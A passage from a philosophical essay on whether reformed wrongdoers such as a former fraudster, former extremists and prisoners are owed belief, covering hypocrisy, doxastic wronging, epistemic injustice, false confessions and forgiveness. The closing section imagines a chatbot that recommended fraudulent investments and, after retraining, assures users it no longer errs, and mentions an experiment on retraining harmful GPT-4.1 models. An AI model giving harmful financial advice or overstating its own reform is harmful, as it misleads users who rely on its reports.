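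Tom can check this with a calculator, so he doesn't need to trust Dana about it. But she knows about the problem because she once had it, and he might never have done the sum if she hadn't described it. He can't check everything she tells him. If she says that by the third false report she no longer felt she was lying, he has to take her word for it.

### Knowledge, sincerity and standing

Tom can ask whether Dana knows what she is talking about, whether she means it, and whether she has the standing to say it. Fricker requires the first two, knowledge and sincerity, of a trustworthy speaker. Dana could lack standing and still be right. Isserow and Klein (2017), in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority*, imagine a woman with a wardrobe full of fur coats who criticises a friend for buying a mink. The coats cast doubt on her commitment to her principles, but she may be right about the mink and have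 good reasons for what she says.

Dana's fraud gives less reason to doubt her sincerity here than when she warned her friend about the pension scheme, because it is hard to see what she would gain if Tom reported a loss unnecessarily. But because of the fraud, she may not have the standing to reproach him. Someone who doesn't separate the question of her sincerity from the question of her standing could ignore a correct warning because he resents the person who gave it.

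### What experience of wrongdoing teaches

A former offender may have special authority because she knows how the temptation felt. An honest manager can tell Tom that fraud is wrong, but he already knows that. Dana can tell him that her own fraud didn't look like fraud when she began, only like a way to get past an awkward month.

Her knowledge is still limited to one case. She knows how she started, but not what would have stopped her, since nothing did until the police arrested her. If she says a stricter auditor would have stopped her, she is guessing. And because the public mostly hears from fraudsters who got caught, their advice may miss the methods that are best at avoiding detection.

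People who are still tempted may also be more willing to listen to someone who has been in their position. Researchers have tested this with former extremists.

Another argument is that a former offender speaks against her own interest. *Don't Kill the Messenger* (Koehler, Clubb and colleagues, 2023) reviews research suggesting that people find a statement more credible when it damages the speaker's interests, and that criticism of a political party's policy changes more minds when it comes from a member of that party. But Dana lost her income from fraud when she went to prison, so she now gives up little by condemning it and might earn speaking fees. Former extremists can face serious danger for speaking out, but critics say that some of them want money or publicity, and Koehler and colleagues suspect that audiences often can't see what these speakers risk or give up.

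### The reluctant convert

Someone who has come to accept a view she once opposed may seem a particularly good advocate for it. DiPaolo (2018), in *The word of a reluctant convert*, takes this idea from *Alciphron*, a dialogue by the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley. DiPaolo defines a reluctant convert as someone who wanted not to adopt her new outlook and critically resisted it before she did, though she may have no doubts about it afterwards. One of his examples is the writer C. S. Lewis, who as a young man seems to have found the thought of believing in God a burden. Another is the lawyer Michelle Alexander, who once thought it was crazy to call American mass imprisonment a "new Jim Crow", after the old segregation laws, but later became one of the best-known defenders of that description.

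Critics cannot easily dismiss a reluctant convert by saying that she believes what she always wanted to believe. She also understands the people she is trying to persuade, because she used to raise their objections herself. A convert who was eager to leave her old outlook is easier to dismiss, since those who still hold it may take her eagerness as a sign that she never really understood it.

DiPaolo judges a convert's belief by how she inquired, and doesn't claim that reluctance by itself makes the belief more likely to be true. Her reluctance may have made her less gullible and led her to consider more alternatives, but an impartial person could have inquired just as carefully. A hearer should therefore want to know which objections she considered and how she answered them.

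This analysis fits a former extremist better than Dana, because an extremist who once thought violence was justified has changed his mind, while Dana probably knew all along that fraud was wrong. Reluctance is also easy to claim, and it makes a conversion story more impressive. Something the convert wrote against the view before she accepted it is better evidence that she was reluctant.

Converts may also overcorrect. *Conversion, Causes, and Closed-Mindedness* (DiPaolo, 2020) raises the worry that conversion can lead to "epistemic self-licensing". Psychologists use "moral self-licensing" for the tendency of people who have done something good to feel freer to do something bad. Similarly, someone who has given up her childhood beliefs may feel that she has proved her open-mindedness and can ignore the next objection. A former extremist might then see recruitment in every angry teenager. Tom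 should be careful if Dana tells him that every fund manager is a crook, since that is a claim about people she has never met.

Critics could also call a convert pliable, because someone who has changed her mind once may change it again. DiPaolo thinks they are more likely to call her dogmatic, because psychologists have found that attitudes people have thought hard about tend to last. He concludes that converts do better than other advocates in some respects and worse in others, and that only empirical work can show how much conversion matters.

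### Speakers chosen for their stories

Even if every reformed wrongdoer is careful and sincere, audiences may hear from an unrepresentative few. Suppose 90 out of 100 former fraudsters began by hiding a small loss, and 10 set out to steal from the start. If a conference organiser invites only those 10 because their stories seem better, the audience may hear nothing false and still get the wrong idea of how fraud usually begins. A listener who has only a bad month to explain would not recognise his own situation in what they describe.

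Some anti-extremism programmes openly select and shape their speakers. Koehler and colleagues describe a Danish performance in which five selected former extremists each spoke for about ten minutes from a theatre company's scripts. The scripts may have been accurate, but a listener who judged the speakers' sincerity by their words was partly judging the company's writing. Dramatic accounts can also put people off. *Students' view of a primary prevention seminar* reports that when a former right-wing extremist visited German schools, detailed descriptions of violence made some pupils uncomfortable.

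### How credible audiences find former extremists

Governments and charities use former extremists as messengers partly because they assume audiences will find them unusually credible. Koehler and colleagues tested this on 2,082 British adults. Everyone read a short warning about recruitment by the extreme right. One group saw no source, and the others saw it attributed to a former right-wing extremist, a victim of extreme-right violence, a social worker or a police officer. Participants then rated how trustworthy, accurate, fair, complete and unbiased the warning was.

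The researchers combined the ratings into an index on which zero is the average and the standard deviation is 0.92. They also asked three questions about ethnocentrism, meaning hostility or indifference to other cultures, and used the answers to represent sympathy with the far right. The last column below estimates, from their regression coefficients, how people one standard deviation above average in ethnocentrism would rate each version:

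| Source of the warning | Average rating | Estimated rating, high ethnocentrism |
|---|---|---|
| None given | −0.09 | −0.39 |
| Former extremist | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Victim | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Social worker | 0.11 | −0.14 |
| Police officer | 0.14 | 0.01 |

On average, participants found the warning no more credible from a former extremist than from an unspecified source, and most credible from a police officer. These differences were small, as the source explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in ratings.

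Koehler and colleagues conclude that former extremists lack credibility with the audience that matters most, people sympathetic to the far right. That group gave former extremists below-average ratings, but it rated the unattributed warning even lower. Naming a former extremist as the source may therefore have helped a little with these readers, though less than naming a police officer. The results are a good reason not to assume that former extremists have a special advantage, but a weaker reason to stop using them.

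The experiment was also quite different from the situation in which a former extremist might be most useful. Someone can think that immigration has not enriched British culture without having any connection to violent groups. Participants read a few sentences warning them against joining such groups, rather than talking to someone for months about leaving one. Koehler and colleagues accept that individual former extremists can be credible because of their expertise or personality. A member of a neo-Nazi group who wants to know whether his friends will come after him if he leaves might reasonably prefer to ask someone who has left one.

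CNA's guide *Choosing Credible Messengers for Preventing Violent Extremism* (2026) advises people who run prevention programmes not to assume that former extremists are more credible than official messengers. It cites the experiment by Koehler and colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm their results.

### Whether the warning changes what people do

An audience can believe a speaker without changing its attitudes or behaviour. Researchers in Germany randomly assigned 50 school classes, with 564 pupils, to attend a former extremist's seminar or not. According to *A former right-wing extremist in school-based prevention work*, the seminar's aims included reducing far-right attitudes and delinquency, and the researchers followed up about half a year later. Walsh and Gansewig (2021), in *Involvement of Former Extremists in German Prevention and Education*, report no clearly documented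 positive effects compared with the control group. Yet according to Koehler and colleagues, there were signs in the trial that pupils considered the speaker authentic and credible.

The trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. If, hypothetically, 4 per cent of a group of 280 pupils would otherwise have drifted towards the far right, that would be about 11 pupils. A seminar that prevented half of them from doing so would leave 5 or 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Still, the result means that a rapt audience is not proof that a talk worked.

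A positive result would have been hard to interpret too, because the control groups in both the German trial and the trial of the Danish performance had no session. Neither trial could separate the effect of a former extremist speaking from the effect of anyone speaking. A 2021 review that Koehler and colleagues cite found no study that had clearly measured how effective former extremists are.

Similar care is necessary with programmes that employ former gang members to prevent shootings. Suppose a mediator with a criminal past visits a young man who is planning revenge, and no shooting follows. The young man may have believed what the mediator said about prison, or the mediator may have known whom to phone or kept him talking until he calmed down. If the mediator's contacts prevented the shooting, the programme would have succeeded even if the young man thought him a liar. Woodard's epistemic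 community service raises the converse problem, since a former believer's efforts to persuade others could be good evidence that she has changed even if they persuade no one.

### Hypocrisy and the standing to give advice

Tom may feel that a woman who hid losses for years has no right to tell him to report his. If she is still hiding losses, his complaint is that she is a hypocrite. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with hypocrisy, and therefore about whether the complaint can still apply once she has reformed.

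According to Isserow and Klein, R. Jay Wallace thinks hypocritical blame is wrong because it offends against the equality of persons. Everybody has an interest in not being blamed, and a hypocrite who condemns others for something he excuses in himself treats his own interest as more important than theirs. In *The Unique Badness of Hypocritical Blame*, Fritz and Miller discuss a related condition, that a person has the standing to blame someone for violating a norm only if she isn't hypocritical about blame for violations of that norm. If a reformed Dana blames herself for her fraud as severely as she blames other fraudsters, she would seem to meet this condition.

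Isserow and Klein think that hypocrites undermine their claim to moral authority, usually by saying one thing and doing another. A moral authority, in their sense, is someone whose guidance a community takes especially seriously and whose approval and disapproval carry extra weight. They object that Wallace's account does not explain hypocritical advice or praise, which he deliberately sets aside. They also imagine a man who condemns cheating at cards, cheats, and always secretly repays the people he has cheated. He seems to be a hypocrite, but he may care more about his own victims than about anyone else's, whereas Wallace's account suggests he should undervalue them. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) responds to several recent challenges to the view that hypocrites lose standing by implicitly denying moral equality.

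Isserow and Klein's account fits Dana's case better, because she is advising Tom, not blaming him. They say a person who changes her moral views does not necessarily lose her moral authority, since she may have reconsidered carefully. But they think moral authority requires reliable goodness, so a very bad person can lack it without being a hypocrite. Dana could therefore be consistent and still have no moral authority over Tom. She hardly needs any to point out that his accounts will be £51,000 short, though she would need more to call him a disgrace for considering it.

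If Dana were still hiding losses, her hypocrisy would also be evidence. Isserow and Klein concede that when an animal-rights campaigner secretly eats bacon, people may begin to doubt her judgement about which products are cruelty-free, or suspect that her standards are too demanding for anyone. Tom could likewise wonder whether Dana believes her own advice or whether a fund manager can realistically follow it, but he would have no reason to doubt the sum.

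People do not always follow these distinctions when judging who may give advice. In *Do as I say, not as I've done*, Effron and Miller (2015) found in experiments that observers thought advisers had more right to warn against a misdeed if they had suffered for it. The people receiving the advice were also less angry. On this evidence, Tom would take Dana's warning better because she went to prison. But her time in prison does not make the warning more accurate, except about what can happen to fraudsters. Advisers in the experiments also emphasised their suffering when they wanted to establish their right to speak, so someone who gives a moving account of prison may be doing so partly for that reason.

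### Why admitting the past changes the case

Psychologists Jordan, Sommers and colleagues give another reason people resent hypocrites in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017). They argue that condemning a wrong signals that the speaker doesn't commit it, and a hypocrite's signal is false. In their studies, condemning a wrong made a speaker seem morally good, even more than saying directly that she behaved well. Participants also judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied directly about their own conduct. One study was an online experiment with 619 people, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*.

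The most relevant finding for Dana is that participants did not negatively judge "honest hypocrites", who condemn something but admit that they do it. Their conduct contradicted their values as much as other hypocrites' did. Jordan told ZME Science (2017) that people considered honest hypocrites no worse than those who committed the same wrong without condemning anyone. Admitting to an unrelated wrong did not have this effect. So if Dana wants to warn Tom about hiding losses, she should tell him that she hid losses herself, because confessing to something else, such as drunk driving, won't help.

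An admission removes one false impression but can create another, because "I used to do this" suggests that the speaker has stopped. If Dana is still hiding losses, her confession misleads people rather effectively. These experiments measured how people judge a speaker morally, not whether they follow her advice.

Isserow and Klein discuss a humbler form of admission, which they call a "disowning preface", such as "do as I say and not as I do". It lowers the speaker's claim to authority, so she has less to lose when her conduct falls short. Dana can do better by saying "I did this for six years, and this is how it went", which also lowers her claim to authority but tells Tom how she knows.

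Complete candour may still be unpopular. In *On being honest about dishonesty* (2023), Huppert and colleagues studied people who take nuanced positions on lying, and a summary from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) says that people who admit to such a position can be judged even more harshly than hypocrites. Suppose Dana thinks her first hidden loss harmed nobody, because the fund recovered within a week. If she says so, Tom may conclude that she hasn't changed. If she says every hidden loss ends in ruin, he may like her better but learn something false. This gives former offenders another reason to overcorrect, at least in public.

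### Taking moral advice on trust

Suppose Tom now asks Dana a harder question. A colleague at another fund is hiding losses, but he has a sick child and will probably make the money back. Tom asks whether it would be wrong to keep quiet, and Dana says it would. Tom can't check her answer with a calculator, and he wonders whether he may simply believe her.

The philosopher Alison Hills argues that people should seek moral understanding, not just true moral beliefs. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain why and apply the reasons to new cases. If Tom reports his colleague only because Dana told him to, he may do the right thing without knowing what makes it right. He would need to ask her again if another colleague hid a smaller loss.

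A defender of moral testimony can reply that Tom is fond of his colleague and may be looking for an excuse to do nothing, so asking someone less involved is a responsible way to correct for his bias. If investors are about to put in their savings, it is also better for him to do the right thing on trust than the wrong thing on his own judgement. This seems correct, and it is compatible with much of what Hills says. Tom can act on Dana's answer today and still try to understand it, and he can ask for her reasons. If she says that the investors would want to know, and that they have children too, he can weigh that himself.

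Whether her record counts more against her moral judgement than against her factual reports depends on why she did wrong. If she knew that fraud was wrong and committed it for the money, her moral judgement may have been sound even though she was dishonest. People often fail to do what they know is right. Isserow and Klein cite research in which professors of ethics were no more likely than other professors to act on their own moral views.

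A former extremist may have the opposite fault. If he sincerely thought violence was justified, his record is evidence of terrible moral judgement but not of lying. A hearer could reasonably believe him about who attended the group's meetings but be more cautious about his views on when violence is permissible. He has since changed his mind, but like Marjorie, who gave up her conspiracy theory, he may have reached his new view the same way he reached the old one.

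Isserow and Klein note that philosophers dispute whether anyone is a moral expert in general but mostly accept that a person can be an expert on a particular moral issue. Dana might be unusually perceptive about honesty with money and no better than average about anything else. Tom would find it hard to test this, because although he can look up an auditor's name if she gets it wrong, he may never find out if she is wrong about what he owes his colleague.

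## Whether a reformed person is owed belief

A man who struggled with alcohol for years has been sober for eight months. At a university reception he turns down every drink, but the visiting speaker spills wine on his sleeve. When he gets home, his wife smells it, and he sees in her eyes that she thinks he has relapsed. *Doxastic Wronging* (Basu and Schroeder 2018) uses this case to defend the idea that we can wrong people by what we believe about them, apart from what we do, which it calls doxastic wronging. Dana is in a similar position if she has reformed, tells her friend the truth about the pension scheme and sees that he doubts her.

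### Whether a belief can wrong someone

The husband feels hurt, although he can see why his wife might reasonably suspect him. The argument that she has wronged him goes roughly as follows:

1. His wife owes him an apology.
2. People owe apologies only to those they have wronged.
3. If she apologised for not asking questions first, or for the look that gave her away, but went on believing that he had been drinking, the apology would be incomplete.
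4. So at least part of the wrong lies in the belief itself.

The second premise depends on a distinction between owing someone an apology and being wise to offer one. In another of Basu and Schroeder's examples, Daniel misses lunch with a friend because his father is dying. Apologising would be gracious, but he doesn't owe his friend an apology, because he had a good enough reason not to come.

The third premise seems right about what would satisfy the husband, but it has another explanation. If his wife says she is sorry for not asking him first but still hasn't asked him, he may well doubt that she is sorry. The apology would then fail because it was insincere, and that wouldn't show that she should apologise for the belief.

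Evidentialists, who hold that only evidence determines what it is rational to believe, can reject the first premise. Suppose that before the reception the wife thought there was a 10 per cent chance that her husband would drink. He would come home smelling of wine nine times in ten if he had been drinking, and once in forty if he hadn't. When he comes home smelling of wine, she should put the chance that he has been drinking at 80 per cent. If she has only followed her evidence, she has as good an excuse as Daniel had. On this view she could wrong her husband only through her conduct, for instance by refusing to listen to him or by telling his employer.

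Some philosophers add that beliefs can't wrong anyone because people don't control them. A tornado doesn't wrong the owner of a house it destroys, and beliefs may be no more voluntary than tornadoes. Basu and Schroeder reply that people's interests affect which questions they settle and how much evidence they demand. They point to tobacco companies, which demanded more evidence for the inconvenient answer about smoking and lung cancer than for the convenient one. This shows that people can adjust their standards of evidence to suit their interests, but it gives no reason to think they should.

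### Raising the standard of evidence

Basu and Schroeder accept much of the evidentialist's case. They think it would not be much of an apology if the wife said she was sorry for a belief that was false but otherwise met every standard for a rational belief. They conclude that a rational belief never wrongs anyone. To preserve the claim that she wrongs her husband, they argue that the moral considerations against a belief raise the amount of evidence it requires. Philosophers call this view moral encroachment. Basu (2021), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, distinguishes moral encroachment, which is about when a belief is justified, from doxastic wronging, which is about the part that beliefs play in relationships.

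If moral encroachment is correct, the wife might need much stronger evidence to believe that her husband is drinking again than to believe that he is biting his nails again. For example, the first belief might require a probability of 95 per cent and the second only 75 per cent. If her evidence made each 80 per cent likely, she could then believe that he was biting his nails, but should suspend judgement about the drinking.

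Enoch and Spectre object in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* that this gives the husband much less than he wants. Suppose his wife doesn't conclude that he has relapsed, but her confidence that he has rises from 10 to 80 per cent. He would still be hurt, for the same reason. A higher standard for belief doesn't require her to stay at 10 per cent, and it is hard to see why she should, given what she can smell. He may also want her to believe that he is sober, which she doesn't do if she suspends judgement.

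A bolder view is that she owes it to him to believe he is sober even if the evidence is against him. Enoch and Spectre reply that she could hardly do this knowingly, because she would have to think that the evidence showed he had been drinking and that she believed otherwise for the sake of their marriage. He might not be pleased to hear this either. He presumably wants her to look hard at the evidence and conclude that he is sober, which is partly a wish that the evidence were different. Enoch and Spectre compare him to someone who longs for another person to find them attractive and may be severely disappointed, though the other person has done nothing wrong. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because nobody expects an apology for a lack of attraction.

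The objection about degrees of confidence is hard to answer, and it applies to Dana too. After the refused bribe and her warning, her friend was 54 per cent sure that the pension scheme was fraudulent. Changing the standard for belief wouldn't change that figure.

Enoch and Spectre accept that the wife may owe her husband other things. She may have a duty to hear his explanation, to look for some evidence before making up her mind, and perhaps to stop looking once he has answered her. These are duties about what she does, so an evidentialist can accept them too.

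### When someone else pays for the mistake

Suppose the husband is about to drive their daughter to the airport. His wife will hurt his feelings if she wrongly believes that he has been drinking, but their daughter may be injured if she wrongly believes that he is sober. Both mistakes are morally serious, so moral encroachment seems to require stronger evidence for both beliefs. If each belief requires a probability of at least 95 per cent, she should suspend judgement whenever the probability that he has been drinking is between 5 and 95 per cent.

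The same thing happens if Dana asks her friend to recommend her as treasurer of a charity. He would need strong evidence to believe that she was still dishonest, because that would be a grave thing to think of someone who had changed. But he would also need strong evidence to believe that she had reformed, because a mistake would harm the donors. Moral encroachment therefore protects Dana from hasty condemnation without entitling her to belief. She could have a stronger claim to belief if the harm of doubting a reformed person *lowered* the evidence required for believing her. Enoch and Spectre describe that extension as highly controversial, and here the donors' interests would count against a lower requirement anyway.

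The wife can act before she settles what she believes. She could reasonably call a taxi even if the chance that he had been drinking were only 20 per cent, because an unnecessary taxi fare is minor compared with a crash. Her husband may still feel insulted, but she can tell him truthfully that she would do the same with anyone who smelled of wine. Dana's friend could similarly recommend her for a post that gives her no access to the charity's money. He may be generous enough to risk his own savings on her, but the donors haven't agreed to let him risk what they gave to the charity.

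### Credibility deficits

According to Bublitz's *When is Disbelief Epistemic Injustice?* (2023), Miranda Fricker holds that hearers should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that he is telling the truth. If prejudice makes them give him less, they do him a testimonial injustice. Her central example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom the jurors disbelieve because of his race. Their disbelief is a wrong separate from the conviction. Bublitz also quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that "it is an insult and it may be an injury not to be believed".

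If Dana's friend has evidence that makes it 70 per cent likely she is telling the truth, but he puts the likelihood at 40 per cent, he has given her a credibility deficit. If the evidence warrants only 40 per cent, there is no deficit, even if she has reformed and is telling the truth. Bublitz argues that epistemic injustice requires an epistemic mistake. So if a speaker's reform has left no evidence that her hearers could find, they can doubt her without doing her this kind of injustice.

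It is less clear whether discounting a speaker's word because of a criminal record is a testimonial injustice. Miranda Fricker is mainly concerned with prejudice about social identities such as race and gender, and according to Bublitz she at least partly excludes previous convictions. There is good reason to treat convictions differently, since a fraud conviction can be real evidence that someone lies, but hearers can exaggerate that evidence. Bublitz proposes a broader account that covers any unwarranted loss of credibility that comes from generalising about a group and harms the speaker, whether or not the hearer is to blame. Under that account, if Dana's crime was an assault, someone who doubts her about pensions because "criminals are liars" may well do her an injustice.

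Even a sound generalisation about fraudsters doesn't settle what to think of Dana. Basu and Schroeder discuss John Hope Franklin, a Black member of an elite Washington club whom another member mistook for staff. Nearly all the members were white and nearly all the staff were Black, so the statistics seemed to support the mistake. Discussing a similar case, Enoch and Spectre reply that a statistic about a group is a good basis for a conclusion about one person only if there is reason to think that person typical. Suppose 60 per cent of convicted fraudsters deceived people again. A hearer who knew only about Dana's conviction might start from that figure. If he also knew that she had refused a bribe in private and still quoted the figure, he would be ignoring some of his best evidence.

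### Confessions and denials

Hearers can also believe a speaker too readily. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who teaches in a prison near Chicago, argues in the APA blog's *Pitted Against Yourself* that the criminal justice system can give the same person both too much credibility and too little. One of her students, whom she calls D, was 15 when he went to a police station to view a line-up as a witness. Officers separated him from his father and questioned him without a lawyer, and he confessed to murdering an elderly woman in a carjacking. He withdrew the confession once he was back with his family. The court believed the confession rather than the retraction and sentenced him to 80 years.

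Hearers can usually believe one person without finding another less credible, but anyone who believed D's confession had to think his denial was a lie. Lackey points out that to convict, jurors have to distrust the denial and also trust the confession, often without strong evidence to support it.

People trust confessions partly because they can't imagine confessing to something they didn't do. Yet in one experiment that Lackey cites, 69 per cent of participants falsely confessed to crashing a computer program. Crashing a program is far less serious than murder, but false confessions also contributed to 71 of the 113 homicide cases in which DNA evidence had cleared a convicted person in the United States by 2016. Like the figures for informants, the homicide figures come only from wrongful convictions.

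A confession can also create evidence that seems to confirm it. In another experiment, 61 per cent of people who had witnessed a staged theft changed their identification after learning that someone else in the line-up had confessed. A juror who treated the confession and the new identification as independent evidence would be counting the confession twice.

Lackey (2025), in *Episteme Writing Workshop*, adds that some prisoners express deep remorse for things they didn't do, and that this testimony can be the central factor in granting parole. She calls the wrong done to them "agential testimonial injustice". It occurs when officials obtain a statement by bypassing, exploiting or subverting a person's capacity to respond to reasons, for instance with threats or deceptive promises, and then give it more credibility than it deserves.

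If parole boards expect remorse, they may take a denial of guilt as proof that the prisoner hasn't reformed. This is understandable, because a guilty person who denies his crime is lying or deceiving himself. But an innocent person who denies it is telling the truth. Suppose a board sees 100 prisoners, who respond as follows when it asks whether they committed the crime:

| Prisoners | Admit it | Deny it |
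|---|---|---|
| 5 innocent | 1 | 4 |
| 40 guilty and reformed | 36 | 4 |
| 55 guilty and unreformed | 44 | 11 |

On these invented numbers, 55 per cent of the prisoners are guilty and unreformed, compared with 58 per cent (11 of 19) of those who deny the crime. A denial is therefore almost no evidence that a prisoner is guilty and unreformed. But if the board assumes that every conviction is correct, it will leave out the four innocent prisoners and conclude that 73 per cent (11 of 15) of those who deny the crime are unreformed.

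A board that releases only prisoners who admit their guilt also gives innocent prisoners a reason to lie, as some Shafi'i jurists did to truthful accusers. The board can avoid this by giving more weight to evidence that doesn't depend on an admission, such as how a prisoner behaved when he could have gained by behaving badly. It doesn't have to believe denials, most of which are false in the example (only 4 of the 19 deniers are innocent).

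### Trusting people to make them trustworthy

H. J. N. Horsburgh wrote in 1960 about therapeutic trust, which aims partly to make the trusted person more trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Victoria McGeer's example of parents who leave teenagers in charge of the house or the car. The parents believe the teenagers may well abuse their trust, but hope being trusted will eventually make them more responsible.

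Richard Holton gives a more difficult example, which *The Practical Rationality of Trust* quotes. A shopkeeper discovers that a man she recently hired has just been convicted of petty theft, and she has to decide whether to trust him with the till. Holton thinks she can decide to trust him without first convincing herself that he is honest, because relying on something only requires planning on the supposition that it will happen. If the till holds £200 and there is a 20 per cent chance that he will take it, trusting him costs £40 on average. She may think that a fair price for giving him a chance to go straight.

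Suppose that after lunch the till is £50 short, and the man says he gave a customer a refund and forgot to write it down. It might do him good if his employer believed him, but that doesn't make his story more likely to be true. Hieronymi argues in *The reasons of trust* that our reasons for trusting someone in a particular matter concern whether he is trustworthy in that matter, and that the value of trusting him is a different consideration. She suggests that the more we have to appeal to the value of trust in order to trust someone, the less we really trust him. If the man found out that his employer had accepted his story for the sake of his rehabilitation, he would realise that she hadn't believed it.

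A defender of therapeutic trust could reply that trust often makes people more trustworthy, and that its effect on the man is evidence about him. This is a good reply when the trust comes before the conduct it might influence. If leaving him in charge of the till makes him less likely to steal, his employer has a reason to expect him to be honest tomorrow. And if he knows that she generally takes his word, he may be more reluctant to lie to her. But once he has told her about the refund, her decision to believe him can't affect whether it happened.

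She can still treat him as though the refund were genuine. She might write off the £50 and leave him in charge again the next day, while privately thinking he is as likely as not to have taken it. This would give him another chance without requiring her to believe something she lacks evidence for. *The Value of Trust* also recognises trust that goes beyond the evidence, but concludes that trust should normally follow the evidence.

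### Promises that the statistics count against

Suppose the man promises never to steal again, although most people with his record steal again. According to Enoch and Spectre, Berislav Marušić argued in 2015 that someone who promises or resolves to do something can be right to believe that he will do it, even when the evidence shows that he probably won't. This has some appeal from the man's own point of view. If he used the reoffending rate to predict whether he would steal, he would be overlooking that the choice was his.

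His employer, though, can't make him keep his promise by resolving that he will. She can treat the promise as evidence that he intends to be honest, but his record weakens that evidence, much as the partner's earlier lies weakened his promise in the money game.

Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, ask how someone could wrong another person by what she believes about him. They find this puzzling because moral considerations don't bear on whether a belief is true, and the considerations that do seem to leave morality with nothing to add. Their answer draws on P. F. Strawson's contrast between taking part in a relationship with someone and viewing him from outside, as something to manage or treat.

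An employer who judged a man with a criminal record only by the reoffending rate would be taking the outside view. She would be ignoring his ability to explain himself and to hold himself to his word, and he could fairly resent that. This is a strong reason to ask him what happened and take his answer seriously, but a weaker reason to believe an answer that doesn't make sense.

Even if Marušić is right about promises, his view doesn't help Dana with her warning. She can promise never to deceive her friend again, and her resolve may help her keep that promise. But her resolve doesn't affect whether the pension scheme is fraudulent, so her friend has to judge the warning by the evidence.

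### Forgiveness and belief

Green (2021), in *Forgiveness and the Repairing of Epistemic Trust*, argues that forgiveness has to repair epistemic trust as well as change how the forgiver feels. In one of his examples, Madeleine has an affair, ends it and confesses to her husband, Martin. He loves her and wants to forgive her, but he finds himself second-guessing what she says about where she has been, what she has bought and how she feels. He even relies less on her competence, although the affair did nothing to reduce it. He feels he needs a view of their life together that doesn't depend on hers.

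An affair usually involves lies, which could explain most of Martin's doubts. But Green claims that moral wrongs in general affect epistemic trust. Unlike a thermometer, a person is typically a reliable source only if she is paying attention and has some goodwill. When she wrongs someone, she gives him reason to think that her values and aims conflict with his, and so a reason not to rely on her, however much she knows.

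This argument is strongest for the victim. If Dana assaulted a man, he may reasonably doubt whether she would bother to warn him about a bad investment, and whether she meant well if she did. The assault gives her friend, who has known her goodwill for years, much less reason to doubt her. Green's argument can explain why a victim and a bystander could reasonably differ in how much they believe the same speaker. But it doesn't show that an assault makes someone a less truthful witness in general.

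For Green, forgiveness involves a commitment, which may be conditional, to move from blame towards openness to repairing the relationship. Epistemically, Martin has to stop letting the affair dominate his view of what Madeleine can contribute as a source of information and a partner in reasoning. He also has to become more open to her showing that she deserves his trust. He can't do this merely by thinking about something else. Someone who gives up revenge and never mentions the wrong again may not have fully forgiven it if he still sees the other person as fundamentally a cheat.

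Forgiving Madeleine's affair doesn't require Martin to lose all his doubts or believe whatever she tells him. If he finds a hotel receipt from last week in her coat, he can ask about it and disbelieve a weak explanation while still forgiving her for the earlier affair.

Green also considers what Martin could do if Madeleine confessed but never acknowledged that she had wronged him. If her conduct since then showed a new commitment to the marriage, he could choose to see her mainly in light of it. This would often improve his judgement, because her recent behaviour is better evidence of her present honesty than the affair is. However, Green also encourages victims to focus on things like mitigating circumstances or the wrongdoer's good qualities. This can correct the judgement of a victim whose resentment makes him notice only bad signs, but it would distort his judgement if he stopped noticing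 bad signs at all.

People can also forgive someone without believing her, or the reverse. One of Dana's former investors might forgive her but still keep his savings away from her. Another might accept that she was now scrupulously honest and still hate her for the rest of his life. Green doesn't claim that victims must always forgive. He finds it plausible that whether a victim should forgive an unrepentant wrongdoer depends heavily on whether other people would protect the victim afterwards. Dana's friend lost nothing in her fraud, so he has nothing of his own to forgive, but he still has to decide whether to believe her.

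### What hearers owe a reformed speaker

Of the things Dana can fairly ask of her friend, a fair hearing is the easiest to justify and belief is the hardest. He should let her say what she knows about the scheme and ask for her reasons before he makes up his mind. Philosophers who disagree about whether beliefs can wrong anyone can agree on this, since Enoch and Spectre accept a duty to hear someone out and Marušić and White's Strawsonian approach also supports one. Hearing her out might take him half an hour. He doesn't owe that much to every swindler who calls, though, and the people Dana ruined may reasonably refuse to speak to her at all.

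Her friend also owes her an up-to-date assessment. If he formed his opinion of Dana on the day of the verdict and has never revised it, he isn't matching her credibility to his evidence, as Miranda Fricker requires. Moral encroachment gives him a further reason not to conclude from an old conviction that she is still dishonest. He doesn't have to investigate her to keep his opinion current. But a parole board should make more effort than a friend, because it has far more power over the person it is judging. It also shouldn't treat a denial of guilt as if only a guilty person would make one.

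Therapeutic trust supports giving Dana some chance to show that she has changed, but it is less clear who has to give her that chance. No particular shopkeeper has a duty to put her in charge of a till, yet if they all refuse, she never gets one. This suggests that the duty belongs to the community as a whole. A government could help meet it by insuring employers against theft by the former offenders they hire, so that no one shopkeeper bears the whole risk.

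None of these arguments shows that a hearer owes Dana belief regardless of the evidence. If the evidence makes her warning very likely to be true, and her friend rejects it because he can't stand what she did, he treats her unjustly. In that sense he owes her belief, but he would owe the same to a speaker who had never harmed anyone. If the evidence makes it only 54 per cent likely that the scheme is fraudulent, he should be only that confident. This may be painful for Dana if she has changed and can't prove it. Her friend can tell her that he isn't sure and that he hopes she is being honest. That would be kinder than contempt and more truthful than pretending to believe her.

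## AI systems with a record of harmful behaviour

Suppose Dana's friend asks a chatbot about the pension scheme instead of asking her. Last year this chatbot recommended several fraudulent investments. Its developer has since retrained it, and when the friend mentions the bad advice, the chatbot replies that it no longer makes such mistakes. He faces much the same decision as he did with Dana, but he can get different evidence.

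### Whose record counts

The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that generates text using billions of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model and can change them by training it again. The friend might therefore be dealing with the model that gave the bad advice, a retrained version of it, or a new model sold under the old name. The bad advice is evidence about the present model only if that model may still have whatever caused it.

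Models that share a name can respond differently to the same retraining. In an experiment described below, retraining made the largest of OpenAI's three GPT-4.1 models almost as harmless as it had been originally, but was much less effective on the two smaller ones.

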